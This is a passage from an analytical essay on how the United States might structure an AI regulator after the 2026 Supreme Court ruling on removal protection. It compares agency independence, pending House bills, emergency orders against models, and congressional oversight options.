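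The way an agency is funded can also give it some independence. The Federal Reserve pays its costs from its own income, mostly interest on the bonds it holds, without asking Congress each year. The NRC collects fees from the industry, but Congress still decides how much it may spend. Congress can also reduce or end an agency's independent funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, created after the 2008 crisis, draws its budget from the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024, and a year later Congress cut the maximum the bureau may draw by almost half.

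### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission. The law protected them from removal in the same terms as the nuclear commissioners, but the only reason given in their dismissal letters was that their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, challenged her dismissal, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three.

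The court had upheld the same protection for the same commission in 1935, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). The majority now held that the commission's powers to write binding rules, judge cases and sue companies in federal court are all executive, and that the president may dismiss anyone who exercises them. Congress can still protect the members of a body with no executive power, but an AI regulator that could issue orders would not qualify.

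Chief Justice John Roberts defended the result as democratic, arguing that officials the president can remove remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*). The Senate may reject a nominee, but in his view neither Congress nor the courts may make a president keep officials he cannot work with.

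The argument has force, because a commissioner whom nobody elected and nobody can dismiss looks a little like one of Dahl's guardians. But voters choose a president on hundreds of issues at once, and a president in a second term never faces them again. A president can also dismiss an official by email without asking her to explain anything, whereas Bovens's forum asks questions before it passes judgement. And a company that wants a lenient regulator needs to persuade only the president.

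Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that Congress had created independent agencies so that fields such as nuclear energy could "operate at a distance from partisan politics". She predicted that dozens of commissions would become purely executive agencies. As an example of that independence, Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor, told Clark and colleagues that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission resisted Trump's efforts to favour coal in his first term, even though he had chosen most of its members. Freeman strongly doubted that this would happen again.

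Ari Peskoe, also at Harvard, cautioned that the ruling does not explicitly end removal protection at the energy commission. That would require a president to dismiss a member and the member to sue. But under the ruling's reasoning, such a member would be unlikely to win, and Sotomayor included the NRC and the Securities and Exchange Commission among the agencies whose protections were now in doubt.

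The Federal Reserve may be an exception. In *Slaughter* and in *Trump v. Cook*, a case about a Fed governor decided the same day, the court left room for Congress to protect the people who set interest rates from removal, but it did not settle the question. In a May 2025 order, the court had called the Fed a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" that followed the tradition of the first national banks. National Law Review notes that several justices found this exception hard to square with the general rule. An AI regulator could claim neither that structure nor that history, so Congress could not safely model one on the Fed.

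Justice Neil Gorsuch asked in a concurring opinion whether Congress would have given these agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. Congress has already empowered the existing agencies, but it has not yet written its AI law, so it can plan for a regulator that the president controls.

### The White House and the nuclear commission

President Trump had begun to control the NRC more closely before the court ruled. In February 2025 he ordered independent agencies to send their significant draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews regulations for the White House. Earlier presidents had exempted such agencies from this review. Three months later, in the order that set deadlines for reactor licences, he also told the NRC to rewrite its rules with White House help by November 2026. He asked the commission to reconsider the assumption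 that every dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk of cancer.

On 13 June 2025 the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in an email that gave no reason. His term had four years left. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". Hanson said his dismissal violated existing law. It probably did, though the court changed that law a year later. A Republican commissioner, Annie Caputo, resigned that summer, which left two of the five seats vacant for several months.

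In September 2025 the two remaining Democrats on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Bradley Crowell and Matthew Marzano, told a Senate committee that they might lose their jobs if they refused to license a reactor they found unsafe. E&E News had reported in July that a member of the administration's cost-cutting team told the agency to "rubber stamp" designs that the energy or defence department had already tested.

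The commission's reviews began getting faster before Hanson left. This could mean that its staff have dropped pointless work or that they now let doubtful designs through. A commissioner who approved a reactor out of fear would have good reason to hide that motive. But the agency still publishes its safety evaluations, so outside engineers can check them for weak reasoning.

### A commission or an office for AI

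Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, proposes a new agency in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). It would have five members and a chair, because a group deliberates more than a single head does. The agency could investigate companies, require reports, write rules, fine violators and issue emergency orders, and courts would review most of these actions. Sunstein is unsure whether it should license models or take its budget from AI companies. It might report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of its creation, in public and classified versions.

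Sunstein would like the commission to be independent but thinks Congress probably cannot make it so. A president might instead promise publicly to dismiss members only for cause, though Sunstein admits that nobody could enforce the promise. It would make a dismissal more embarrassing, but it would be weakest in the cases that matter most and would not bind the next president.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would have the Commerce Department do most of the regulating. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office, an under secretary for AI security would write the rules and license the outside organisations that assess developers. A LessWrong post, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, criticises the July text for creating the position in one line of its definitions. The commerce secretary would appoint this official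 without a Senate vote, so senators could not use a confirmation hearing to ask the country's main AI regulator about past work for the industry.

The bill limits emergency power more carefully. The secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The secretary would have to give reasons for each order and state what would end it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order.

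Under these rules, officials would have had to write down their evidence for the June 2026 order against Anthropic, and the company could have contested it. The 45-day limit would not have mattered, because the government lifted the order after 18 days. The bill would make this process the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A determined administration might still use export law and claim a different concern.

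The Commerce Department also has a conflict of interest similar to the old Atomic Energy Commission's, because it promotes American business. Lau and colleagues report that it approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers, based on licensing records that a House committee released in November. They also cite a *New York Times* report that the department's agents investigated a large Nvidia customer for smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A spokesman said that the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia holdings linked to Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. None of this proves that the department would favour an AI developer, but it is a good reason for Congress to give responsibility for AI safety to another agency, or at least to give the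 office in charge of it a separate budget and a head confirmed by the Senate.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, which would now create an Office of AI Security. On 19 November she published a summary of the revised bill, which would let states keep stronger laws, but she had not released the text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes by the end of November.

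Three other House members outlined the SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's summary. The act would impose civil penalties and give the government "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office. The announcement promises due process but does not specify which agency would hold this authority, who would run it or who would fund it. The act's sponsors are still asking for advice on the text, so they have time to answer these questions.

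A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security, whose secretary the president can also fire at will, order a shutdown. The bill covers only models that companies offer to others and excludes incidents in structured tests. It therefore probably would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which became publicly known as OpenAI's doing two days before the bill was introduced.

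Representative Pramila Jayapal wants a new authority, funded by charter fees, to charter AI companies (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Congress would also have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more. Giving elected legislators this decision can invite bribery. When American state legislatures approved banks one at a time in the early nineteenth century, bankers bribed legislators for charters. New York ended the practice in 1838 and let any bank open if it met published conditions.

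| | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | Who pays | Who reviews | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | Presumably the president and Senate | The president | Possibly AI companies | Courts | An unclassified risk report |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The commerce secretary | The secretary | Not specified in the summary | Courts, Congress and its audit office | Developers' safety plans and redacted audits |
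| Select or joint committee | Usually party leaders in Congress | Congress, and voters at elections | Congress | Voters | Open hearings and reports, if members choose |
| Commission of inquiry | Whoever the law names | Depends on the law | Congress | Congress receives its report | A report, and hearings if the law requires them |

### Watching from Congress

Congress can question a regulator without the president's permission. In September 2026, Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI (Keith, 2026). After Democrats won both chambers, Hickenlooper (2026) asked the two candidates for Senate majority leader to consider such a committee, with enough "power and resources" to keep up with the technology. Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer for the post, replied that he preferred a joint committee of both chambers.

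IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026) reports that Van Hollen's committee would not take over legislation from existing committees. It would therefore lack the control over bills that made the atomic energy committee powerful and hard to challenge. Its members could still become too sympathetic to the industry they study. Rotating the membership regularly would help, as would letting the minority party call witnesses and giving other committees access to the same evidence.

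Existing committee heads have shown little enthusiasm for the idea. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from committees like his "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Incoming House chairs have lobbied against a House select committee to protect their own jurisdictions. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer on 1 December, and he has not said whether he supports a joint committee. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that senators had not decided whether to create a committee or whether federal law should override state law.

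Schumer's record gives outsiders reason to ask how open any new body would be. In 2023 he held nine "AI Insight Forums" where executives and other guests spoke to senators in private. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the Senate never published a full record and that the resulting report emphasised funding over safeguards. They think secrecy helped cause later bills to fail because the public never heard the case for them. Schumer blames Republicans for leaving the negotiations, and both explanations could be partly right.

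A temporary commission would be easier to create than a permanent committee because no committee chair would lose jurisdiction for long. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes one that would deliver a first report in six months. Its members would include congressional leaders, former officials, independent experts and AI developers. Baird cites the 9/11 Commission, whose main recommendations became law within months of its report.

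Her timetable is close to the Kemeny Commission's, but in her article she does not ask for the subpoena power that the commission relied on. Developers would also be more useful as witnesses under oath than as members who vote on conclusions about their own companies.

Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee have proposed the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a permanent board to establish the causes of major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. The board could not regulate anyone, and nobody would face liability because of its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. It could open a case only by majority vote, under published criteria. Companies might talk more freely to such a board, but if a president filled it with loyal members, those members could decline to investigate an embarrassing incident.

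The president can still veto any new bill, and he has particular reason to veto one that limits his control over an AI regulator. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats in the new Congress and 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 they need to end a filibuster. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted for it, 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives would have to join them. But Hendrix and Jackson (2026) point out in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas as soon as the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

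### What can replace removal protection

Congress cannot stop a president from dismissing most regulators, but it can make their powers harder for replacements to misuse. Deadlines keep an agency from putting off a decision indefinitely, but the law also has to say what happens when the agency misses one. Under a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a new model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government ran out of time, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A president who wanted to let models through could do so by leaving the agency short of reviewers. If the model instead had to wait until the review was finished, the developer would press for enough reviewers.

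Published reasons give courts something to judge, even when the president can dismiss the official who wrote them. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Reagan could dismiss the head of the car safety agency at will, and he had just won an election promising less regulation. The Supreme Court nonetheless ruled unanimously in 1983 that the agency had not adequately explained why it had given up on airbags. A 1993 executive order also requires agencies to identify the changes that White House reviewers ask for. Congress could put that duty into law and let courts enforce it.

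Baker Botts describes a stronger form of court review in Anthropic's draft bill. The Commerce Department could stop a dangerous model only by asking a federal judge in Washington for an order. This would protect a company from retaliation better than review afterwards, but it would slow the government down in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act's short orders, followed by a hearing, seem a better compromise for a danger that could spread within hours.

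Courts help much less when a regulator is too lenient. A company that receives an order can easily sue, but the Supreme Court held in 1985 that judges should usually not review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. Anyone can petition the NRC to act against a reactor, but courts have generally declined to review the NRC's denials. An AI law could require the agency to answer petitions from a state, an outside evaluator or a whistleblower by a fixed date, and let a court decide whether the answer was reasonable.

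State attorneys general offer a more direct remedy. Under the FRONTIER Act, those who opt in would receive incident reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Voters elect most attorneys general, and no president can dismiss them. An administration friendly to a developer could not drop their case against it. They might sue for publicity or for partisan reasons, but the developer could defend itself in court.

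Inspectors general can investigate an agency from inside, as the NRC's did after Davis-Besse. But Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice and reasons that the law requires. A judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them. The head of the GAO, Congress's audit office, is better protected from dismissal, because he serves a 15-year term and the president cannot remove him. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that he cannot exercise executive power because he answers to Congress, so he can expose a failure but not order a remedy. The July FRONTIER Act would have the GAO report each year on whether private assessors are independent of the AI industry. The act could also let the GAO examine the regulator's unredacted files.

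Reading those files would require people who understand the models. From 1972 Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, with about 140 permanent staff and a board split equally between the parties. It cost around $22 million a year, and a new Republican majority stopped funding it in 1995. The GAO has since built up a science and technology team, but that team serves every committee on every subject. Congress never repealed the law that created the old office, so it could reopen the office by funding it again.
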